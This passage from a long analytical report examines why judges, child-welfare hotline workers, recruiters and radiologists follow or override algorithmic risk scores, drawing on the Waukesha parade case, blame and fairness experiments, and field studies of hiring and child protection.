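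The evidence on race is also mixed. According to a research summary from the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, the extra harshness may fall disproportionately on minority defendants. Earlier studies found that the cycle was stronger for minority defendants in Kansas and for white defendants in North Carolina, while Dippel and Poyker found no statistically significant racial difference in any state.

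### The Milwaukee case

A 2021 case in Milwaukee shows what can happen to an official after a single low bail. Police arrested Darrell Brooks on November 2 for allegedly punching a woman and hitting her with his car. He was already awaiting trial on charges of shooting at his nephew. His bail in that case had started at $10,000 but fell to $500 after the court could not give him the speedy trial he had demanded.

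In the new case, an assistant prosecutor asked for bail of $1,000, and a court commissioner, Cedric Cornwall, set that amount. Brooks's mother paid it. On November 21, Brooks drove through a Christmas parade in nearby Waukesha, killing six people and injuring more than 60.

TMJ4's *Waukesha suspect’s assessment peppered with red flags* reported that Brooks had scored high on both scales of the PSA. According to Fox News, his score for missing court was 4, and the pretrial investigator had recommended supervision and a mental health evaluation. The Milwaukee County District Attorney's Office conceded in a statement that its bail request had been "inappropriately low" and inconsistent with the risk assessment.

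The assistant prosecutor apparently never saw the assessment, so the bail decision that preceded the disaster does not appear to have been a lenient override. District Attorney John Chisholm told county officials that the assessment was not in the computer system, according to WPR's *‘There are no excuses’*. The prosecutor was in the middle of a jury trial and had two dozen other felony cases to review. She saw the earlier bail of $500 and doubled it. Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin debates cash bail changes in wake of Waukesha parade tragedy* (2022) also reports that nobody had uploaded the assessment.

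It is not known whether Cornwall saw the score, so there is no proof that anyone knowingly went against it. When FOX6 News asked for a transcript of the hearing, the court replied that "technical issues" had left it without a recording (*Darrell Brooks trial*).

That did little to protect Chisholm. Commentators called for him to resign or for the governor to remove him, and a group of residents filed a complaint. Chisholm stayed in office after a lawyer hired by the governor's administration found the complaint invalid in January 2022, partly because the residents had not sworn to its truth and had alleged no facts showing neglect of duty.

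The case is good evidence that a single low bail can endanger an official's career, but weaker evidence that the risk score caused the danger. Six deaths after a $1,000 bail would have caused outrage even in a county with no risk tool. The score did give critics something specific to cite, and Chisholm's own office used it as a standard when it admitted the mistake.

Much of the anger also fell on an elected prosecutor, although a commissioner had set the bail. *Prosecutor Politics* (2021) estimates that prison admissions rise in a district attorney's election year about as much as they would if a district attorney of middling severity were replaced with one harsher than 80 percent of those in the state. The effect was larger in contested races and shrank between 1986 and 2006, as public opinion on punishment softened.

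A month after the parade, FOX6 News reported that 25 of the 117 people charged with murder or attempted murder in Milwaukee County in 2021 had been free on bond for another felony. Because the count covers only people charged with these crimes, it cannot show how often people on bond commit them. The station would also have needed to count everyone on bond who caused no trouble, and those people rarely make the news.

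### Surden's prediction about high scores

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law*, the law professor Harry Surden (2019) imagines a judge who releases a defendant with a high risk score, after which the defendant commits a crime. Critics can then point to a seemingly precise prediction that she overrode. Surden concludes that adopting the recommendation is safer for her, because she can always cite the score as her justification.

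He considers this a problem because the score looks more exact than it is and because responsibility for the decision shifts quietly from the judge to the system. He is also concerned that if a private company owns the system, some responsibility passes from public officials to the company.

Surden argues that the public will blame a judge more for a bad release if she overrode the tool, and less if she followed it. Albright's explanation for Kentucky depends on judges believing that following the recommendation reduces their blame. Researchers can test whether that belief is correct by asking members of the public whom they blame.

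### A test with a fatal crash

The political scientists Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two experiments. In the first, all participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The man then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian.

In one version of the story, the judge decided alone. In the others, she had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The advice was either probation, which she followed, or prison, which she rejected. Each person read one randomly chosen version and rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10. The results combine two samples meant to represent the US population. One had 923 people who passed the attention checks in an online survey, and the other had 1,842 people from a national survey panel.

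People blamed the judge slightly more when she had received advice, whether she followed it or not. Compared with deciding alone, following the algorithm raised her blame by about 9 percent of the scale (0.8 of a point on the original ratings), and rejecting its advice raised it by about 6 percent. The difference between these two increases was no larger than chance could produce. If Surden were right, the judge should have received clearly more blame for rejecting the advice than for following it.

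Readers put some blame on the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm, so a general distaste for algorithms does not explain the results. The advice also did not affect whether people said they would vote for the judge.

The 9 percent figure is weak evidence that following advice makes a judge's position worse. The researchers point out that the stories with advice were worded differently from the story without it, and this alone might have drawn more attention to the judge's choice. Comparing the judge who followed the algorithm with the one who rejected it reduces this problem, because both stories mention advice.

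The second experiment, in March 2022, had 1,423 new participants and tested only the algorithm. The differences went in the same direction but were smaller, and none was statistically significant. Together, the experiments suggest that following an algorithm gives a judge little or no protection from blame by the average member of the public, but they don't establish that it harms her.

### When following advice looks like not deciding

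Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy suspected that people thought the judge had abdicated her responsibility. In the second experiment, they asked whether the decision had reflected the judge's evaluation or the algorithm's, and which it should have reflected. People who read that she had followed the algorithm were more likely to say that she should have relied more on her own judgment, and those who said so also blamed her more.

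The researchers estimate that this belief accounts for about 66 percent of the extra blame for following the algorithm. But the extra blame in the second experiment was small and could have been due to chance, and the part explained by the belief equals 1.7 percent of the scale. Blame may also lead to the belief, since someone who is already angry with the judge may be readier to say that she should have thought for herself. The researchers warn that this kind of analysis can easily give wrong results and that their finding is not very robust.

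If they are right, when a judge repeats the score as her whole explanation and the outcome is bad, the public still holds her responsible and also thinks she didn't do her job. She would do better to explain why the score persuaded her. Judges in Esthappan's courtroom usually announced that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions, and they may be getting less protection from blame than they think.

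Blame varied around this average with participants' trust in experts. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, those with the most trust blamed her about 33 percent more than those with the least. Only participants with very high trust, a minority of the sample, blamed her more when she rejected the advice than when she decided alone. Most participants seem to have thought that a judge may reasonably disagree with an expert, even when the outcome is bad.

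### The average voter and the judge's worst case

Judges may therefore be acting on a fear that most voters' reactions would not justify. They have good reason to worry about a release that goes wrong, but much less reason to think that an algorithm's approval will protect them from blame or that its disapproval will add much to it.

One reply is that a judge has to fear an opponent with a budget, a victim's family on television, or a newspaper that covers the case every day for a month, rather than the average voter. The participants in the experiments read only one short, neutral account. An experiment by Roberts and Edwards (1989), which Huber and Gordon cite, shows how much the account matters. Almost all the people who read a newspaper report of a sentence wanted a harsher one, but far fewer thought the sentence too lenient after reading a detailed account of the court proceedings.

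In a campaign, an opponent chooses which facts to mention. If a judge released a defendant who then harmed someone, the opponent will advertise the defendant's risk score if it was high and leave it out if it was low. The judge will then have to explain the low score, and the points system behind it, to people who have just seen a photograph of the victim. Voters in a real campaign could therefore punish a lenient override more heavily than the experiments suggest, but it is harder to see how a campaign would make a low score protect the judge more.

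Albright cites research by Almog and colleagues (2024), who found that mistakes were worse for decision-makers when an AI system could publicly overrule them. A high risk score that comes to light after a released defendant commits murder may have a similar effect on a bail judge, even though no algorithm overrules the judge in public.

Aaron Persky's recall in California suggests that official advice can fail to protect a judge in a real campaign too. In 2016 Persky sentenced a Stanford athlete to six months in jail for sexual assault, following the probation department's recommendation (Fordham Law News, 2018), but voters still removed him. The recommendation came from officials rather than an algorithm, but that may not matter much, because participants in the drunk-driving experiment treated the two sources alike.

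*A Silent Corrupting Force*, a working paper by Gordon and Yntiso, examined more than 22,000 sentences in six California counties. Other judges became markedly harsher when campaigners announced the effort to recall Persky, but there was no comparable jump when the recall succeeded. The announcement seems to have changed what judges thought could happen to them, and after that they may have learned little from the result of the vote.

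Judges' beliefs about blame can thus affect defendants even if they are wrong, and a judge has few chances to correct them. Most releases cause no scandal, so she rarely learns whether a recommendation would have protected her from blame. She can learn only from other people's scandals, such as those of Persky and Chisholm, and neither would encourage her to rely on a recommendation to release.

A judge who fears blame and doubts that the algorithm's advice will protect her from it has good reason to keep overriding recommendations to release. Kentucky's judges often overrode such recommendations, but the overrides alone do not show why.

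Kentucky's records could provide a more direct test by comparing judges in their last term before retirement with colleagues who planned to run again. If the recommendation worked by protecting judges from voters, it should have changed the retiring judges' decisions less, because they had no election left to lose. If it changed their decisions just as much, deference to the legislature or the convenience of not having to give a reason would be the more likely explanation.

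## Legitimacy in the eyes of the people judged

A judge may want to satisfy defendants as well as voters. Courts rely on defendants to come back on the right day, obey the conditions of their release and often negotiate a plea, and no court could force every defendant to do all this. A judge therefore has reason to care whether a defendant thinks he was treated fairly, and she may depart from a risk tool's recommendation because she believes a decision based on a score would seem unfair to him.

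### How people judge a procedure

The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler developed the main theory of why people accept decisions that go against them. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), they argued that people judge an authority by how it reaches its decisions as well as what they get from it. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker had earlier argued that people want a say because it may change the result. Lind and Tyler found that people value a chance to speak even when it can't change the result, because it shows that the authority regards them as members of the community.

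Simmons (2018), in *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System*, applies procedural justice theory to defendants. The theory holds that people look for a chance to give their side, a neutral decision-maker who applies the same rules to everyone, respectful treatment, and someone they can trust. Trust can come from a thorough explanation of the decision or from a sense that the judge is one of their own, which many defendants lack.

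Tyler and colleagues interviewed more than 400 prisoners and found that their satisfaction with a sentence depended substantially on how fair the process seemed, rather than on the sentence's length. In separate interviews with over 1,500 people, Tyler found that belief in the law's legitimacy significantly influenced whether they obeyed it. These are people's own reports, and someone who already respects the law may both obey it and think better of its officials. The evidence is therefore stronger that fair procedures satisfy people than that they make people obey.

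*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews the research and notes that a chance to speak helps only if people feel that someone listened. Explanations have to seem sincere, and specific ones work better than vague ones. The people who ask for reasons are usually the ones who lost.

### Why a score makes a poor reason

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that a court differs from other ways of settling things because the person affected takes part, by presenting evidence and arguments for a decision in his favour. A score calculated before the hearing leaves him little to argue with. Simmons argues that a person who knows a program has in effect already made the decision also knows that he isn't speaking to whoever really decides.

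Milton Fosque, convicted of drunk driving in Pennsylvania for the third time, made a similar complaint. A sentencing tool the state was then preparing would have put his chance of reoffending at 49 percent, partly because he was a man and lived in a city. When he was told this, he objected that the tool left out how long he had been sober since his arrest. He said "That ain't right" about "using statistics to determine what's going to happen to me". The judge did not use the tool when sentencing him.

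Fosque's two complaints are not equally strong. The first was that the tool left out his sobriety, which was relevant and which a judge could consider. The second was that it assessed him by other people's behaviour. Allport made the same objection to group odds, and it applies equally to a judge's hunch about what a year of sobriety means.

The law professor Sonja Starr accepts that a court may count a person's past crimes against him, because they are things he did, but objects to counting his age, sex, schooling or finances, because these only describe who he is.

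Most of the PSA passes this test. The 21-year-old in the Kentucky jail would get seven points for new arrest, and only the two for his age are based on who he is. If the judge told him that he already had a case pending and missed a court date last year, he could answer that he was in hospital that day, but he could not give that kind of answer about his age.

A judge who feels she owes the defendant reasons can often find them in the record that produced the score. That obligation gives her cause to override only when she can't turn the score into a reason she would give him to his face. If judges act on this duty, they should override most often when a recommendation depends heavily on facts like age. Virginia's judges did resist harsh recommendations for young defendants, but they would have done the same out of mercy, so this doesn't show that they felt a duty to explain.

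### Numbers as a source of authority

The historian Theodore Porter reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argued that officials turn to strict quantitative rules when they are weak or distrusted, because a decision made by rule doesn't look like their personal choice. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which made its cost–benefit calculations more formal when railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its choice of projects. Experts in a more secure position could insist on their own judgment, as British actuaries did in the nineteenth century.

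On this view, a score should help a judge whose community suspects her of prejudice, so we would expect her to follow it or at least mention it, while a judge with a secure reputation can more easily override it. The judges in Esthappan's courtroom who opened hearings by announcing a statistically validated assessment acted as Porter would expect. Porter's argument overlaps with reputational cover, but it applies even if nobody later comes to harm, because the score is supposed to make the decision acceptable at the time it is made.

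Some evidence suggests that distrust of officials makes machines more attractive. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had few Black officers. But while a camera only records whether a car crossed a line, a risk score draws on past arrests, which reflect where the police have chosen to patrol. People who distrust the police therefore have reason to distrust the score as well.

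Even a well-made score can look biased. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in 2016 that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black defendants about twice as often as white ones. The tool's owner replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Simmons explains that both claims can be true.

Suppose that 60 percent of people labelled "high" risk reoffend and 20 percent of those labelled "low" do, whatever their race. In one group of 100, the tool labels 50 people high, and 20 of them don't reoffend. Another 40 people labelled low don't reoffend either, so the tool has wrongly labelled 20 of the 60 people who don't reoffend, or 33 percent. In a second group of 100, it labels 20 people high, and 8 of them don't reoffend. Another 64 labelled low don't reoffend either, so the tool has wrongly labelled 8 of 72, or 11 percent.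 People labelled high are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but those who don't reoffend are three times as likely to be labelled high in the first group.

Simmons points out that a judge's own predictions would have the same problem, but defendants may see it more easily in a published tool than in a judge's private reasoning. Overrides do not reliably fix it, because in some Virginia courts they favoured white defendants.

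### Human and machine judges compared

Chen and colleagues tested how much fairness people think is lost when an algorithm replaces the judge. Their first experiment, in September 2020, used 1,710 people chosen to resemble the US population. Each read a story in which a man loses a case and is refused a refund for a camera, denied bail on a drug charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

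The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how the decision was made. If the algorithm held a hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The descriptions of both the human and the algorithm stressed their competence. In the bail story, for instance, each could predict John's behaviour "to a very high degree of accuracy".

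On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. The gap was about the same in the case about a camera as in the one about a prison sentence, even though sentencing involves judging blame. In a second experiment, which used only the bail case and had 5,086 participants, the gap was 0.58 points. Fairness ratings were 0.29 points higher when there was a hearing and 0.30 points higher when the decision was understandable.

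People rated an algorithm that offered a hearing and an understandable decision about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues conclude that courts could use hearings and understandable decisions to close the gap in perceived fairness between algorithms and human judges. But these improved ratings of human judges at least as much, so when both offer them, the human is still rated about half a point fairer.

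The second experiment also asked people what they thought of each decision-maker. In a statistical analysis of their answers, doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap in fairness ratings and doubts about its thoroughness for 27 percent. Whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and whether John felt he could voice his arguments for only 2 percent. The analysis relies on strong assumptions, including that no unmeasured attitude affects both the fairness ratings and the other answers. If it is roughly right, observers care more about whether the decision is correct than about whether a human listened, which weakens the argument that algorithmic scores are inherently illegitimate.

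### When the machine only advises

All the courts in the research on overrides leave the final decision to a human. Studies that do the same are closer to real bail hearings than studies in which an algorithm decides alone, and they find much less objection to algorithms.

Simmons had 600 people recruited online read about a bail hearing for a man arrested for armed robbery. Half read that an experienced judge set bail using her own judgment, and the other half read that she accepted the recommendation of an accurate computer program. Bail was either $4,000 or $20,000. The table shows the share who thought the process was very or somewhat fair to the defendant.

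| Bail set | Judge alone | Judge following the program |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 84% | 80% |
| $20,000 | 81% | 83% |

The program made no clear difference, but with about 145 answers in each group, the survey could have missed a real difference of several points. Of the 286 people in the program groups who explained their answers, only 60 mentioned the program, and 43 of those thought it made the process fairer. Several said that a computer has no prejudices, which is close to Porter's reasoning.

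The case was also an easy test for the program, because few readers had reason to feel aggrieved on the defendant's behalf. About 60 percent of people in the $4,000 groups thought the bail too low, and only about a sixth of those in the $20,000 groups thought it too high. Chen and colleagues' readers, by contrast, read about a man who lost. Since the people who want reasons are mostly those who lose, the survey provides little evidence about defendants whom judges jail on a program's advice.

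People's views of algorithmic advice seem to depend heavily on how accurate they think it is. Simmons describes a study of 3,369 people by A. J. Wang. Respondents who knew nothing about an algorithm's accuracy thought it less fair for a judge to consult one than to consult sentencing guidelines or a psychologist. When Wang told them that the algorithm was the most accurate of the three, they preferred it 66 percent of the time. They still disliked it when it was only as accurate as the others.

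Wang's respondents approved of an algorithm they believed was the best available. A judge who was honest about the PSA's modest accuracy might not win the same approval.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach varied how much a human contributes to the decision. They asked 1,598 Americans recruited online about police searches, school admissions and refugee placement. Each person read about one way of deciding and rated its fairness from 1 to 7 in all three settings, without knowing the outcome.

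| Who decides | Average fairness | Average perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human, who uses an algorithm and always analyses the case too | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Human, who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone, with no override possible | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People thought it fairest when an official had the algorithm's advice and also worked through the case. Much of that preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for perceived accuracy, so people seem to like the combination mainly because they expect better decisions from it. Their dislike of the algorithm deciding alone did not disappear, so accuracy cannot explain all of it. (The sample was 63 percent male and unusually well educated.)

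None of this gives a judge a reason to depart from the advice. People gave the highest rating to the official who always examined the case, but the story does not suggest that she often disagreed with the algorithm.

### Unexplained overrides and explained scores

A judge who overrides a tool without giving a reason replaces a statistical decision with a human one, but the defendant still doesn't know why he is in jail. The closest evidence on whether he would find the human decision fairer comes from Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024). They showed 4,250 people in Germany refusals from public authorities, including one to a mother who had applied for a bilingual daycare place. Some letters ended with an official's signature, while others stated that the decision was fully automated.

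The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. Some gave none, some said only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, and others listed the general criteria. The most specific letters also explained either why the application had failed (the daycare centres the applicant chose were full) or what would have changed the result (applying to centres further away). The table compares each letter with a human decision that came without reasons, in points on a scale from 1 to 7. Its figures are calculated from the researchers' statistical model.

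| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| Criteria, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| Criteria, and why this application failed | +0.82 | +0.64 |

People thought an unexplained human decision was fairer than an unexplained automated one, but they rated an automated decision with specific reasons well above an unexplained human one. If the same is true of bail, an unexplained override may seem fairer than an unexplained score, but less fair than a score whose basis someone has explained to the defendant.

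In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, by contrast, an algorithm that people could understand averaged about 4.3, still below the 4.6 for a human whose reasoning nobody could follow. The different explanations may account for the contrast. Chen and colleagues' participants learned that John could work out how much each factor had mattered, but they didn't learn what had counted against him. Henning and Langenbach's letters gave the actual reason, which shrank the gap between human and machine from 0.58 points to about 0.2. That fits the theory's claim that people want reasons about their own case, though the two studies also differ in country and subject.

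The letters that told applicants what would have changed the result did nearly as well overall as those that told them why they had failed. The judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study did not find the first kind of explanation useful, but an applicant can act on it by applying to a different daycare centre next time.

In the table, an uninformative sentence about "applicable regulations" raised the rating of a human decision by 0.40 points, about half as much as real reasons did. A judge who says only "flight risk" may get similar credit. Chen and colleagues worry that courts could exploit this by holding long hearings that change nothing or giving soothing explanations that are untrue. How fair a procedure seems is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the court treated people fairly.

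Applying these results to overrides takes some guesswork, because nobody in the German study lost their liberty and no official rejected a machine's advice. If a defendant knows the tool recommended his release, a harsh override without explanation might look worse than an ordinary unexplained decision, since he has an official estimate in his favour and doesn't know why the judge ignored it. An experiment could test this by varying both whether the judge follows the advice and whether she explains her decision. The experiments with the drunk driver varied whether the judge followed the advice, but they measured blame after a death, not fairness to the defendant.

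The participants in all these experiments were also onlookers rather than the people being judged. Chen and colleagues, for example, asked participants to guess whether John felt he had a good chance to speak. Someone who has sat through a four-minute hearing may value a human judge less than a reader who imagines a careful judge does.

### Whether judges depart for this reason

These experiments show that a judge who cares about legitimacy has good reason to hear defendants and explain her decisions. They don't measure why judges override a tool, because none of the participants were judges. To conclude that a judge departs from recommendations out of concern for legitimacy, we would also need to know that she has this concern, that she thinks following the tool would look unfair, and that this changes her decision.

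The evidence from judges themselves is indirect. Some told Pruss that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, but mostly when she prompted them.

The wish to give defendants an explanation is harder to reconcile with what judges do in court. In the Illinois counties that Stemen and Griffin observed in 2022, judges often gave no reason for their bond decisions. A judge who departs from a score because she feels she owes the defendant an explanation would presumably give one. Where judges give no reasons for most decisions, this motive can account for at most a minority of overrides.

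The law does little to make judges explain themselves. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that was based partly on a confidential report the defendant had no chance to answer, but it later confined that rule to capital cases. A federal appeals court held in 2005 that sentencing judges must address a defendant's main arguments, but two years later the Supreme Court decided that a brief statement could be enough, even if it didn't address them. Simmons thinks algorithms strengthen the case for a real duty to explain, because nobody can infer a judge's reasoning from the record if that reasoning came from a formula.

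A court could test whether judges override scores because the scores are hard to justify to a defendant's face. It would require judges, in randomly chosen cases, to explain their decisions to the defendant in person. If this is their motive, they should depart from the scores more often in those cases, especially when a harsh recommendation depends on the defendant's age. But the requirement might also lead judges to depart less often, because a judge who cannot convincingly explain to a low-scoring defendant why she is jailing him may release him instead.

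## Overrides in child protection, hiring, medicine and immigration detention

Judges face most of the pressures that might explain overrides, so the effects of each are hard to separate. Decision-makers in other fields face only some of these pressures. For example, child-abuse hotline workers and company recruiters aren't elected, and few rejected job applicants get an explanation. If these workers and recruiters also override statistical advice often, elections and a duty to explain can't be necessary for frequent overrides, though they may still influence judges.

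### Hotline workers and a faulty score

When someone calls the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the call, which means sending a social worker to investigate the family. Since August 2016 the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses county records, including welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health records, to estimate how likely each child is to be the subject of another call or to be placed in care outside the home. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's score for removal from home is 18 or more, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decline to screen in the call if a supervisor approves.

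The county later discovered that a software fault had miscalculated some scores, often because a database query returned zero for a family that had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Most errors were small. The researchers excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice about those.

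Workers screened in 66 percent of the calls labelled mandatory, so they overrode the label about a third of the time. They screened in 57 percent of the calls given that label only because of the fault. They therefore overrode mistaken labels more often, but they still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others. When a score was too high, they reacted clearly only if it was in the top band.

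Fear of blame could explain this difference, since overlooking a child in danger is the error that makes the news. A simpler explanation is the fault itself. Records missing from the software probably made many families look safer than they were, and workers could see those records when they opened the file.

Later decisions about these families suggest that the workers were right to be concerned. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether the family needs services. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. But this evidence has the same selection problem as the evidence on bail, because nobody visited the families that workers screened out to check whether their children were safe.

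This is some of the best evidence that people can override a tool for good reasons, but the task was easier than the one judges face. The workers caught a mistake in the tool's inputs with the correct inputs in front of them. To improve on a working tool, a judge has to know something the inputs leave out or weigh the inputs better than the formula does.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could see the underlying records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. Someone who has always worked with the score may be worse at spotting a bad one. The scores came without explanations. A list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, or it might have looked so complete that workers stopped opening the files.

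### What the score changed

The county kept screening in about 45 percent of calls after it introduced the tool, probably because it was already investigating as many families as it could. As in Dane County's bail trial, the advice changed who was affected more than how many people were. Among calls whose corrected scores met the mandatory threshold, the share screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent. The share of investigations that ended without services fell from 63 to 56 percent, which suggests that workers were choosing cases somewhat better. But this is a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the tool may have contributed.

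Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, workers screened in about the same share whether the displayed score was high or far too low. This makes it hard to explain why the screen-in rate rose when the tool was introduced. Perhaps workers learned from using the tool which family histories to worry about, and applied that lesson even when the score was wrong.

Workers also overrode a third of the mandatory labels by declining to investigate families with very high scores. Such a decision exposes the worker to blame because it will be hard to defend if a child dies. If workers acted only from fear of blame, they would make very few of these overrides. But each one needed a supervisor's approval, so the worker shared responsibility for it with someone else, which a bail judge usually can't do. The county presumably required approval to discourage these overrides, but the requirement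 may also have made them safer for the worker.

### Racial gaps in investigations

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines four years of screening decisions in Allegheny County. Following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the screen-in rates for Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. Pruss quotes the researchers' explanation that workers did this by "making holistic risk assessments and adjusting for the algorithm's limitations".

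*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes these overrides as corrections of erroneous decisions, but the smaller gap doesn't establish that the decisions were wrong. If Black families have higher scores because officials have watched them more closely in the past, overriding the scores spares some families a needless investigation. If the scores reflect real danger to the children, the overrides leave some of them unprotected. To tell which happened more often, researchers would need to know what became of the children whose scores the workers overrode.

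The later field experiment *Better Together?* (2025) found that giving child protection workers access to an algorithm reduced the racial gap in investigations among children with low risk scores. The researchers suggest that workers may fall back on stereotypes without a score, but that when they see a low score, they compare a Black child with other low-risk children. The workers told the researchers that they wanted greater equality, so the score might not have the same effect on workers with other beliefs or training.

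These findings are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had a tool with the tool alone, while *Better Together?* compared workers who had a tool with workers who didn't. A worker and a tool together could produce a smaller racial gap than either would alone. That is more encouraging than the results in some Virginia courts, where overrides widened the gap.

### Recruiters who overrule a job test

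Recruiters face little public pressure, so their overrides help test explanations that depend on such pressure. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test of skills and personality that rated them green (best), yellow or red. Recruiters saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. The figures here come from a 2017 revision, and the study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018.

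The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half of those who had left did so within 99 days, and workers spent the first several weeks in paid training, so turnover was expensive. The firms introduced the test at different sites on different dates, so the researchers could compare sites that had it with sites that didn't yet. The test increased the time that new workers stayed by just over 25 percent.

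Hoffman and colleagues count an "exception" each time a recruiter hires someone with a worse rating while turning down someone with a better one. Let *Y* and *R* be the numbers of yellow and red applicants hired, and let *g* and *y* be the numbers of green and yellow applicants not hired. The number of exceptions is

$$Yg + R(g + y).$$

The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the largest number possible with the same applicants and the same number of jobs. For example, a recruiter has five green, three yellow and two red applicants for two jobs, and hires one green and one yellow. The four remaining greens were rated above the yellow who was hired, so there are four exceptions. Hiring both reds would have produced 16, because each would have been chosen over eight better-rated people. The exception rate is therefore 25 percent. The average across the firms was 22 percent.

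Unlike a simple override rate, this measure accounts for how many people the recruiter had to hire and who applied. But it isn't directly comparable to the share of recommendations that judges override.

Recruiters who made more exceptions hired worse workers. Their hires stayed 6 to 7 percent less time for every 10 percentage points (one standard deviation) that the recruiter's exception rate was higher, even in comparisons of recruiters at the same site with similar applicants. This suggests that recruiters did not make exceptions only when they knew something useful about an applicant, because those who made more would then have hired better workers. The test also helped less at sites where recruiters made more exceptions.

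Like courts, firms have a selection problem, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Hoffman and colleagues partly got around it by looking at people whom a recruiter passed over one month but who started work later. Applicants rated green who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14 percent longer than that red applicant, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4 percent longer, but that estimate was too imprecise to mean much.

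The data don't include job offers, which is a weakness. If every green applicant turns a job down and the recruiter then hires a yellow, the hire is recorded as an exception even though the recruiter didn't choose to pass over the green applicants. The results were similar when the researchers used only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Recruiters might also have chosen faster workers who would leave sooner, but data from the firms that measured output showed no sign of this.

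Recruiters had information from interviews and résumés that the test lacked, yet their exceptions appear to have made hiring worse. This matches the finding that most bail judges' overrides reduce accuracy, although the recruiters faced no pressure from elections, victims or newspapers. Overconfidence in interviews is a likely cause, though recruiters may also have favoured applicants they liked. Hoffman and colleagues call both "bias" in their model because either would lead to the same hires.

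The recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's judgment may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

### Radiologists and the risk of a lawsuit

A doctor reading an X-ray assesses something that is already true or false, such as whether the patient has pneumonia, while a bail judge forecasts what someone will do. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on forecasts has mostly looked at people who reject good advice, whereas research on diagnosis has mostly looked at people who follow bad advice. A doctor who trusts a false alarm, for example, may order an invasive test that the patient doesn't need.

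Radiologists can also make too little use of good advice. In an experiment for *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists read cases with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not.

The radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as separate evidence even though both came from the same image. If a radiologist and the AI both notice the same shadow, their agreement should raise her confidence less than a second test would. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the AI alone or a radiologist alone than to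 a radiologist with AI advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which dividing cases between automation and doctors led to more accurate diagnoses than using either for every case.

The radiologist had useful private information that the AI lacked, the clinical history, but it didn't help her judge when to trust the AI. The experiment used past cases, so her answers could not harm a patient or lead to a lawsuit. People can evidently give advice too little weight even when they have no reason to fear blame.

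A doctor who makes a harmful mistake may have to defend it to a jury. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice.

When the AI recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable if she followed the advice. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect her in the same way. Standard care is normally the safe choice for a doctor, so the AI's recommendation seems to have made nonstandard care easier to defend. This is closer to reputational cover than anything in the drunk-driving experiments, where people blamed a judge no less for following an algorithm.

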